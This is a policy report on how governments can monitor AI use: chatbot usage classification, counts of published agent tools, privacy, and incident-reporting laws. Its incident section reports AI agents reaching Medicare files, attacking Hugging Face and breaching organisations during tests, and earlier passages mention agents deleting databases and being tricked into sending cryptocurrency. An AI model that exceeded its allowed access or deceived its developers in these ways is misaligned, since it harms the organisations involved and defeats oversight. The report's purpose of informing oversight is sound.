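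### How classification errors distort rare uses

Models make mistakes when they sort conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it assigned 94% to the right one of 20 headings. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%, although the team thinks the test data was partly responsible. Errors of this size have little effect on the estimate for a common use such as programming, but for a rare use, the misclassified conversations can outnumber the real cases.

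Suppose 2% of chats are high-stakes, meaning that a wrong answer could seriously harm someone. A classifier catches 80% of these chats but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 chats, it would flag 160 of the 200 high-stakes chats and 490 of the other 9,800. The company would report 650 high-stakes chats, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true share. About three-quarters of the flagged chats would not be high-stakes.

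An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of high-stakes chats that the classifier catches, here 0.80. Specificity is the share of other chats that it rightly leaves alone, here 0.95. The share that the classifier reports is the sum of its correct and its false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

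Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and for rare uses its accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. With an observed share of 6.5%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 60% would raise the estimated true share only from 2% to 2.7%. But if the company estimated the 5% false-alarm rate by having people check 1,000 ordinary chats, the margin of error would extend from about 3.6% to 6.4%, and the corrected share could be anywhere between 0.2% and 3.7%. If the real false-alarm rate were 7%, the formula would give a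 negative number. An official should therefore ask how many conversations people checked by hand and whether those conversations were a random sample.

Classifier errors also distort trends. If high-stakes chats doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported figure would rise only from 6.5% to 8%. If the company instead improved its classifier so that it wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary chats rather than 5%, the reported figure would fall from 6.5% to 5.5% even if usage stayed the same.

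The formula holds only if the error rates stay the same from one group of chats to another, and they often don't. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate rating of how concerning each conversation was, and found that the mistakes clustered around particular topics. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If many people start looking for jobs in January, such a classifier would flag more chats even if misuse had not risen.

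People may not agree on the correct labels to measure the classifier against. Stein asked 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning to label 100 agent tools each by broad O*NET area. They agreed with the model 78% of the time, but their agreement with one another was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stein judged the model's choice of individual tasks to be even less reliable and used only the broad areas. "High-stakes" is probably at least as hard to agree on as an O*NET area, so a government should define it with examples before asking several companies to count it.

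### What a government could ask for

Stein and colleagues give a use for each figure that they want governments to request, and for most of them a comparison with data already collected elsewhere:

| Figure | What it would help a government to do | Comparable data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of requests | Follow the growth of AI applications | The EU's 45 million user threshold for large online platforms |
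| Requests by industry | Spot overreliance or dependence on a few suppliers in critical sectors | The US Census Bureau's business survey |
| Requests by region | Compare economic outcomes with AI use | Regional figures on digital inclusion |
| Minutes of downtime | Limit the harm from outages as reliance grows | UK monitoring of payment services |
| Purpose of requests | Decide which uses regulators should look at first | US monitoring of how patients use drugs |
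| Degree of tool use | Judge how far AI could act on its own | None |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Study overreliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Payment data supplied to the ONS |
| Declined requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | EU reports on platforms' moderation decisions |
| Incidents | Prevent repeated failures | Incident reports in other industries |

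A system like Clio could already supply data on the purpose of requests. Sorting requests by industry would take more work, because a conversation often contains no clue about the user's employer. A model host would have to match its business customers to standard industry codes. Many of those customers are software companies that sell to hospitals, banks and shops, so the host might record a hospital's requests under "software".

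### Ways to get the data

The simplest way for governments to get usage records is to ask companies for them. Stein and colleagues suggest that the voluntary agreements under which AISI and its US counterpart test models should also cover usage data. Voluntary sharing is quick, and both sides can adjust the questions as they learn. But it depends on the companies' goodwill, and those that share most may differ from those that share least. A government could learn a lot about the most careful developer's customers but almost nothing about other developers' customers.

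Statistics law offers a firmer basis. The ONS could use its powers under the Digital Economy Act 2017 to make large model hosts report the same figures, for the same month and in the same units, which would remove much of the confusion in the platform comparison. But most of the largest AI companies are American, and it is unclear how far a UK demand would reach records they keep abroad. As with business surveys, a regulator would also not learn which companies were behind the figures.

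The European Union can go further with individual developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information, and can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026. This power is meant to check whether developers obey the Act, so the Commission cannot simply use it to compile statistics. It could more easily justify questions about use that bear on a developer's duty to assess serious risks from its most capable models. The power is also aimed at developers, but an application provider may hold the more revealing records.

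Independent researchers can study AI use without the companies' help. Researchers built the WildChat dataset by offering free access to chatbots and collecting 1 million conversations from people who agreed to share them. Others estimate use from web traffic. Stein and colleagues want governments to fund such work and give researchers access to non-public data.

Donated conversations are unrepresentative because the people who donate them are unusual. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found many requests to write prompts for an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, more users were testing what the models could do or would refuse to do. Programming was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai. Public collections are useful for developing and checking methods, but a government that used them to estimate national use would give too much weight to the habits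 of enthusiasts.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies paste in contracts and source code. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the summary step, and they found no such information in the final descriptions of groups of conversations.

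That is a good result, but Anthropic tested its own system, and the judge was another prompted model, which was right on about 98% of 1,237 test examples. Tamkin and colleagues accept that several layers could fail on the same conversation, and that Clio lacks the formal guarantee some other statistical methods provide, because it publishes free text and not just numbers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges Clio's protections by trying to extract private information from its summaries. A description can also expose a community without identifying anyone in it, for instance by linking a small religious group to questions about a particular crime.

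These objections are much stronger for chat logs than for counts of requests by industry. The counts contain no conversations, so users have little to fear from them. The objections apply to logs even when names are removed and the user consents, since the user cannot consent on behalf of the colleagues in her rota. A government should need a much stronger reason to ask for logs than for counts.

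The protections also remove rare uses, some of which a risk assessor most wants to see. If a company samples 1 million of 100 million conversations and discards groups of fewer than 50, a use would need about 5,000 conversations to appear in the published statistics. If 40 control room operators were asking a chatbot how to respond to alarms, the statistics would not include them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

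Anthropic's safety staff have fewer restrictions when they use Clio to look for misuse. They switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. This allowed them to find a network of accounts that was generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. A government that relies on published reports sees much less detail than the company does.

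As a compromise, a government could agree with several companies on a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether the user appears to be operating industrial equipment. Each company would run the question on its own records, and the government would receive only a count and the classifier's error rates, so no conversation would leave the company. Clio can classify conversations this way, and Anthropic used it before the 2024 US elections to find those about politics and voting. The government would still have to trust each company to run the question properly, or pay an independent auditor to check, and a very small count could itself identify someone.

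Removing names from usage records does not protect commercial secrets. Figures by industry or region could show competitors where a company is weak. Combining companies' figures helps less than usual because there are so few large suppliers. If a government published the total for a sector that two companies serve, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Publishing the figures late or in broad ranges would reduce the damage.

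Full confidentiality also has drawbacks. Stein and colleagues note that if governments promised it when monitoring products already on sale, commercial interests could conflict with public safety. They add that limited publication might promote competition. Under a reasonable arrangement, officials would receive detailed figures in confidence, and totals would be published once they are too old to help a rival. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to delay publication, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell a public body how many hospitals depend on a company's model.

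Some usage records do not exist, and companies cannot access others. The Clio study excluded business customers, and some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. The Economic Index covers API requests only if they go directly to Anthropic, and no developer can see how people use models on private hardware. Banks, hospitals and energy companies have good reasons to choose these more private arrangements, so AI companies probably have the least usage data on the organisations whose failures would do the most harm.

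## Tracking AI agents through published software tools

Governments can learn something about AI agents without access to companies' private records. Programmers publish many of the tools that agents use on searchable public websites, where a public body can collect them without needing permission. Stein collected and sorted 177,436 of these tools, from the 16 months to February 2026, for AISI's March 2026 study *How are AI agents used?*, and used download counts to estimate which were popular.

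### Why a tool shows what an agent can do

A language model by itself only produces text. For an agent to send an email, its software has to provide the model with a tool, in this case a function for sending email. The model writes a request that names the function, the recipient and the message, and the software carries it out. Without the tool, the agent could draft the email but somebody else would have to send it.

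Stein distinguishes three features that affect how risky an agent is. Autonomy is how far the agent can proceed without human direction, which depends on how the user configures it. Goal complexity is how well the agent can plan towards a distant objective, which depends on the model and its memory. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools. Studying tools can therefore show that agents can transfer money, but not whether a person approves each transfer.

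An agent's action space also limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases, and criminals who tricked agents into sending them cryptocurrency. With read-only access, the agents that deleted databases might have misinformed their users, but they could not have deleted anything.

Developers used to build these connections separately for each agent. Samuel Colvin, who helps maintain some of the software involved, recalls in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) that anyone who installed an agent had to implement all its tools from scratch. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, removes much of this work. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers tools and describes them in a form that any compatible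 agent can read. A calendar server might offer one tool for listing appointments and another for creating them.

Published tools can give early warning of capabilities that ordinary users will soon have. An independent developer published a server for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to Claude the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. A government tracking these tools would have had four to eight months' notice. This is a single example, and Stein does not measure how many published tools never catch on.

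### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is roughly a bookmark from another user. Stein added more from Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers, and used two popular lists to help confirm that the search had found the well-known ones. The initial collection contained 73,338 candidates, but many were duplicates, documentation or unrelated code.

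After filtering out duplicates and projects without stars, Stein had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each project's description and decide whether it was a real server with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates. The model also copied each tool's name and description, which produced the total of 177,436 tools, or about nine per server. Since the process relies on developers' own descriptions, a tool that a developer described but never finished would still count.

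The dates are less precise than the totals. Stein dated each server by its creation but read its description only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer created a server in January 2025 and added a payment tool that August, Stein counts the tool from January. This raises the early totals, but they also omit servers that developers deleted before Stein looked, which lowers them.

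Stein estimated popularity from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the standard online libraries for JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download data. All the results about downloads come from these servers, which contain 42,498 tools.

### How the tools were sorted

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did most of the classification. Stein used four labels:

| Label | Categories | Examples |
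|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Perception, reasoning or action | Searching for tickets; working through a biomedical question; sending cryptocurrency |
| Generality | Narrow or general purpose | A wallet that only handles cryptocurrency; control of a whole computer by mouse and keyboard |
| Task | One of 12 broad areas, then a specific O*NET task | Maintaining IT systems; managing finances |
| Stakes | Low, medium or high | Testing software; building websites; making financial trades |

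The model labelled the direct impact of each tool separately, because one server may offer both a tool that reads files and one that edits them. Generality applies to the whole server, since its tools usually work in the same environment.

The stakes scores come from O*NET survey data rather than the model's judgement. O*NET asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation. Stein matched each tool to a task and gave it the score of the occupation that performs the task. Scores below 50 count as low stakes and scores above 75 as high.

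### What developers publish and what people download

The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come second, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads.

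Stein found very few servers for the sectors whose failure would cause the most harm: 186 for healthcare and 19 for energy. These counts are weak evidence that hospitals and power companies make little use of agents, because an electricity company is unlikely to publish its control room's tools on GitHub.

The share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (Stein's summary on AISI's website gives the starting figure as 24%.) Among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub, the share rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyist projects alone cannot account for the change. These companies published less than 5% of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

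General-purpose tools also grew, from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved tools for actions such as controlling a browser or running any code. Of the downloads of perception tools, which only read data, 95% were for narrow ones. Agents that only read data therefore tend to use a connection to one service, while agents that change things increasingly control a browser or a computer. A connection to one service can limit what the agent may do there, whereas a browser lets the agent do anything the user can do on any website where the user is logged in.

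Both trends are much weaker in published tools than in downloads. Over the whole period, action tools made up 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed at around 21%. A government that only counted new tools would have missed the move towards general-purpose ones.

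Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped write the servers. Coding agents often leave traces in a project's history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses a lot of AI help, because text copied from a chatbot leaves no trace. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified 85 of the descriptions as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. Part of the rise could come from developers switching to coding agents that leave such traces.

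### Payment tools and the trial with financial authorities

Most action tools relate to occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. This largely reflects the dominance of software work, since each tool takes its score from an occupation. High-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. However, that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so it is a poor predictor of how many tools an occupation has.

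The count of payment servers is more useful. Stein reports 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, 13 months later. The doubling time follows from the number of doublings:

number of doublings = log₂(1,578 / 47) = log₂(33.6) ≈ 5.07

doubling time = 13 months / 5.07 ≈ 2.6 months

The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same 13 months, doubling every 2.5 months. The number of payment servers seems to have grown about as fast, although this compares servers with tools. Agents have many more ways to pay than they had a year earlier, but the figures are not evidence that developers have become more interested in payments than in other uses.

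It is also unclear how many of the 1,578 servers can make payments. The classifier used four levels: viewing payment information, creating a payment request, paying through a third party such as Stripe, and paying directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency. Stein's text describes the total as servers that can execute payments, but the chart caption describes it as servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only display invoices. A regulator would want the number at each level, especially the highest. Stein finds a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and face less regulatory oversight.

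AISI produced this analysis as part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. It worked with the Bank of England to make the monitor useful for anticipating how people will deploy agents. The authorities could use the counts to spot a trend early, compare it with technology companies' announcements and surveys of the financial sector, and then decide whom to interview and what usage data to request. Stein does not report any decisions the authorities made as a result, so the trial's practical value is still unknown.

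### What a download measures

A download means a computer fetched a copy of a server. A company's test system that sets up a fresh machine 200 times a day may generate 200 downloads a day without anyone using the tools, while an office that installs the same server once and uses it every day for a year generates only one. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely, copies that companies keep internally, and the ready-made connections that users can switch on in a chatbot. Stein concludes that downloads may mostly indicate which tools developers are trying out.

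Records of actual calls to a tool are much more informative than download counts, which can't show how often each user calls it. Sanity, a company whose software manages website content, published figures from its own MCP server in *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them*. Calls rose from 7,400 a month in September 2025 to 521,000 in April 2026. Over that period, 12,300 users generated 1.46 million calls, or about 119 each. Sanity has a commercial reason to publicise growth, but other companies that run MCP servers could keep similar logs.

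Stein estimates tool use from server downloads by counting each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 100 people install a server with four tools for reading files and 16 for changing them, and use it only to read. The method would record 400 uses of perception tools and 1,600 uses of action tools, so action would make up 80% of recorded use when its true share is zero. The method also gives more weight to servers with more tools. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore better evidence about which tools agents have than about how they use them.

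A few servers can change the results because they receive a large share of downloads. The top 1% of servers on NPM (13 servers) received 79% of server downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI received 43%. If the model mislabelled one of these, the error could outweigh thousands of correct labels on obscure servers, but there are few enough for an analyst to check by hand.

Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's counts of use and concluded that the sample leans slightly towards developers, because IT tools account for 90% of downloads but only 80% of uses on Smithery. The lean may be larger, because a table in the study's appendix gives the IT share on Smithery as 65% when counting servers and 75% when counting tools.

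The figures for countries are also inconsistent. Stein gives the US share as about 50% in the results and 57% in the conclusion, and China's share as about 5% in the results but 11% in a table that compares studies. The table covers all kinds of tool while the results cover servers with action tools, which might explain the difference for China. It does not explain the 57%, since the US share in the table is 49.7%. All these figures come from PyPI, whose users are mainly Western, and the results for action tools cover 528 servers up to October 2025. The country figures are also based on the computer's location, so an agent that a German company runs in a Virginia data centre would count as American. The safest conclusion is that the US has the largest share of the downloads Stein could observe.

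### How often people agreed with the labels

The 14 people who checked the broad O*NET areas also checked other labels, each classifying 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. The results vary a great deal between labels:

| What people labelled | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.70 |
| Broad task area (tools) | 74% | 0.57 |
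| Level of payment autonomy (servers) | 83% | 0.42 |
| Broad task area (servers) | 78% | 0.32 |
| General or narrow purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.30 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far the people agreed with one another beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement can be high when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose people label 80% of servers as narrow and the rest as general. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of servers. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31.

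The study's distinction between perception, reasoning and action is reliable, which supports its main trend, but its distinction between general and narrow purpose is not. People who read the server descriptions agreed with the model's general or narrow label 72% of the time. Calling every server narrow would have matched the model about 79% of the time, because it labelled only about 21% as general-purpose. The rise in general-purpose servers' share of downloads from 41% to 50% may well be real, since some of the most popular ones, such as Microsoft's server for controlling a browser, are clear cases. But an analyst should confirm the rise on the most downloaded servers before relying on it.

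Stein reports no human check of the stakes scores, which depend on the least reliable part of the classification. Each tool gets its score from the specific O*NET task it is matched to, and at this level of detail two different models agreed less than 70% of the time. Even a correct match can overstate the stakes. Stein found that medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions, yet both activities would receive a doctor's score. Understating the stakes is probably more serious. A browser tool would count as medium-stakes IT work even if an agent used it to empty a bank account.

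### Why the method will become less informative

General-purpose tools weaken the method because their names and descriptions do not show what task the agent is doing. If an accountant's agent files a tax return through a dedicated server, a monitor can record another download of a tax tool. If the agent instead uses a browser to fill in the form on the tax authority's website, the monitor records a download of a browser tool, as it would for someone booking a holiday. As more agents file through browsers, downloads of tax tools could fall even while agents file more tax returns.

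Stein suggests tracking "skills" as well. These are reusable instructions that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a particular job, such as preparing a monthly sales report, and some people publish them online. Skills are already common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, used them. But tracking published skills would miss the ones that organizations keep private, which would probably include a bank's instructions for approving loans.

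Tools that agents write for themselves are a more basic problem. An agent that needs to convert an unusual type of file can write a short program, run it and delete it without publishing it. So far, AI assistance may have increased the number of public tools by making them easier to write. If agents become reliable enough to make tools whenever they need them, people will have less reason to publish or download any. A falling count could then mean agents had become more capable. Stein accepts that the method would stop being useful at that point.

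One alternative is to observe agents at the websites and services where they act. GitHub already allows this to some extent because coding agents often sign their work. Anthropic notes, in a report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, that coding agents are active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025. Most websites cannot count agents so easily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only seven publish stable details that let a website recognise them. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. If more agents did this, a tax authority could count the returns that agents file, whichever tools they use.

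### What product reviews and developers' records add

The AI Agent Index also helps show how much the MCP study could have missed. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in the index support MCP, so the other ten do not appear to use the standard. Companies that do support it often promote their own private connections instead. The index covers only general-purpose products that were publicly available by the end of 2025, which excludes companies' internal agents and specialised ones, such as those for legal work.

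Reviewing products by hand can show how autonomous agents are, which a list of tools cannot. Staufer and colleagues rated agents from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often fell at both ends of this scale, because an employee sets one up step by step and it then runs on its own whenever something triggers it, such as a new email. The team also found that nearly all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one of these could affect many products at once.

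Such an index is limited because it relies on what companies disclose. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about safety. A year later, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill. They gave the 30 companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four offered substantive comments.

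AI developers can see which tools agents call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's API. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them, compared with 90% of server downloads in the MCP study. The two studies define software work differently, but the gap fits Stein's suspicion that downloads over-represent software developers. The true share of software work among deployed agents may be even lower, because coding agents make many calls for each job and so appear more often in a sample of calls.

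Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude did the classification and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%), where it may matter more, than for the simplest (87%). If customers' agents made 100 million calls a day, 0.8% would still be 800,000 irreversible actions.

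Even Anthropic cannot reliably link an agent's separate API calls into one session, so it may see a share price looked up and an order placed without knowing that the same agent did both. It also cannot tell whether a trade is real or part of a test. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it.

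OpenAI's records suggest that agents are spreading beyond programmers. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and grew fastest among people who are not developers. Users also gave Codex larger tasks. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times for a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

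The same study shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an agent. In one week in June, Codex used at least one external tool in 60.3% of its turns, and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%. ChatGPT has far more users than Codex, so a government that monitored only products sold as agents could miss a large share of tool use.

### Choosing between four methods

Stein compares monitoring public tools with three other methods: collecting information from websites, news and job adverts; interviewing or surveying regulated companies; and obtaining usage data from companies that provide models or agents.

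| | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early signs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Covers many uses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Identifies specific user groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks results down by region | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Is cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

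The ratings are Stein's judgements, not test results, but one example supports the first row. A server that gave agents access to a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in mid-2025. The surveys of regulated companies still did not cover such wallets when Stein wrote the study in early 2026.

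Usage data gets the best ratings overall, but its "yes" for covering many uses assumes that several large companies agree to share their data. Anthropic's records, for example, cover only its own models. Interviews and surveys are the only method that Stein rates "yes" for high-stakes uses, because a regulator can require a bank to describe systems the bank would never publish and its AI supplier may be unable to see. Interviews and surveys are also slow and expensive, so a regulator has to know what to ask.

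Stein therefore recommends using public tools and web scraping to choose the questions, and the other two methods to answer them. If payment servers multiply, the Bank of England could ask a few large banks whether customers' agents are starting payments, and ask model hosts how many calls go to payment tools. This sequence would miss uses that leave no public trace, such as an agent that a grid operator's engineers build privately. Regulators of critical infrastructure should therefore ask about agents regularly, even when the public data show nothing new.

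## How governments learn of incidents

Evidence about how people use AI helps governments anticipate incidents, but to learn of one that has already happened, they depend on someone noticing it, recognising AI's part in it, and reporting it or describing it in public. In several of the best-known cases of 2026, the incident went unnoticed for weeks or months.

### How long it took in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, which is more than half of the total delay.

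The table compares this with other cases from the same year. It counts each delay from the first day of the event.

| Event | Date | Who noticed first | When others learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches Medicare files | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days to the announcement, 9 to the likely cause |
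| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| AI agents under test read Indian organisations' records | Not published | AI developers | India's cyber emergency team issued an advisory on 15 October | Unknown |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and from press coverage, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's announcement. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says Anthropic found its cases when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to check its own agents. Without that attack, the breaches from April might have stayed unknown for much longer.

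Financial Express' *CERT-In alert raises focus on agentic AI guardrails* reports that the Indian organisations did not detect the access themselves. *Agentic AI*, an opinion column by Tewari, adds that each case came to light only because AI developers reviewed their own records and chose to disclose what they found. India's government therefore depended on the companies whose agents had caused the problem to disclose it.

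Victims tend to notice much sooner when something stops working. Tewari also describes an attack in which criminals' AI agents locked a company's files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems went offline. An agent that only reads files leaves everything running, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. If an organisation deletes its access logs after 60 days, an investigator who hears of an event 84 days after it happened will find no record of it. The Indian advisory recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days, which would have been long enough in all the cases above whose dates are known.

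These delays probably understate the problem, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. Most of the cases also arose in developers' own tests, so a government that monitored only customers' use of products would have missed them.

### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents. Developers of general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act.

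| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | The authority in the member state where the incident happened | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
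| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the safety chapter and whose models pose systemic risk | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
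| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

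Article 73 of the AI Act, in the first row, applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. In practice, the EU will therefore not receive many Article 73 reports before the end of 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

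Under the AI Act, the company that supplies a system reports incidents, but the deployer often sees the harm first. If a hospital finds that a high-risk system has contributed to a patient's death, it must immediately inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty helps only if staff realise that the system played a part.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines for doing so. Under the code, developers also provide updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has the same legal duty to report but has not accepted the deadlines.

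In all four cases, the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident or decides one has occurred. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia about the Medicare event within 72 hours of learning of it, the government would still have heard between 47 and 77 days after the event. A shorter deadline would have saved at most 37 days, while earlier detection could have saved up to 74.

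The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

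The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that reads thousands of medical records without injuring anyone would meet none of the first three tests, and would meet the fourth only if it had also deceived its developer. Every developer could therefore comply with the law without California learning of a case like the one in Australia. The EU code seems more likely to cover such a case in Europe, because a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify without any injury.

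None of these laws makes near-miss reporting routine. SB 53 comes closest, because its rule on deception applies even when no harm has occurred. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, and the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that frontier AI companies would have to report incidents promptly to a new regulator. A parliamentary committee then recommended clear deadlines, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to stop regulators from using companies' mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity to penalise them, although regulators could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to hide embarrassing discoveries. But a company that quickly reported a serious failure could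 escape a penalty if the regulator couldn't prove the case by other means.

### The UK's reliance on developers

In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous or adaptive machine learning systems in critical national infrastructure. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI works closely with leading AI developers, which allows them to share information. Narayan added that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which developers fixed before release, and that AISI shares its insights with government departments.

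The answer mentions no channel through which a power company or hospital would tell AISI about an incident. One may exist, but the minister would have had every reason to name it. Developers are also a poor substitute for operators as a source of reports, because they cannot see what happens on an operator's own servers.

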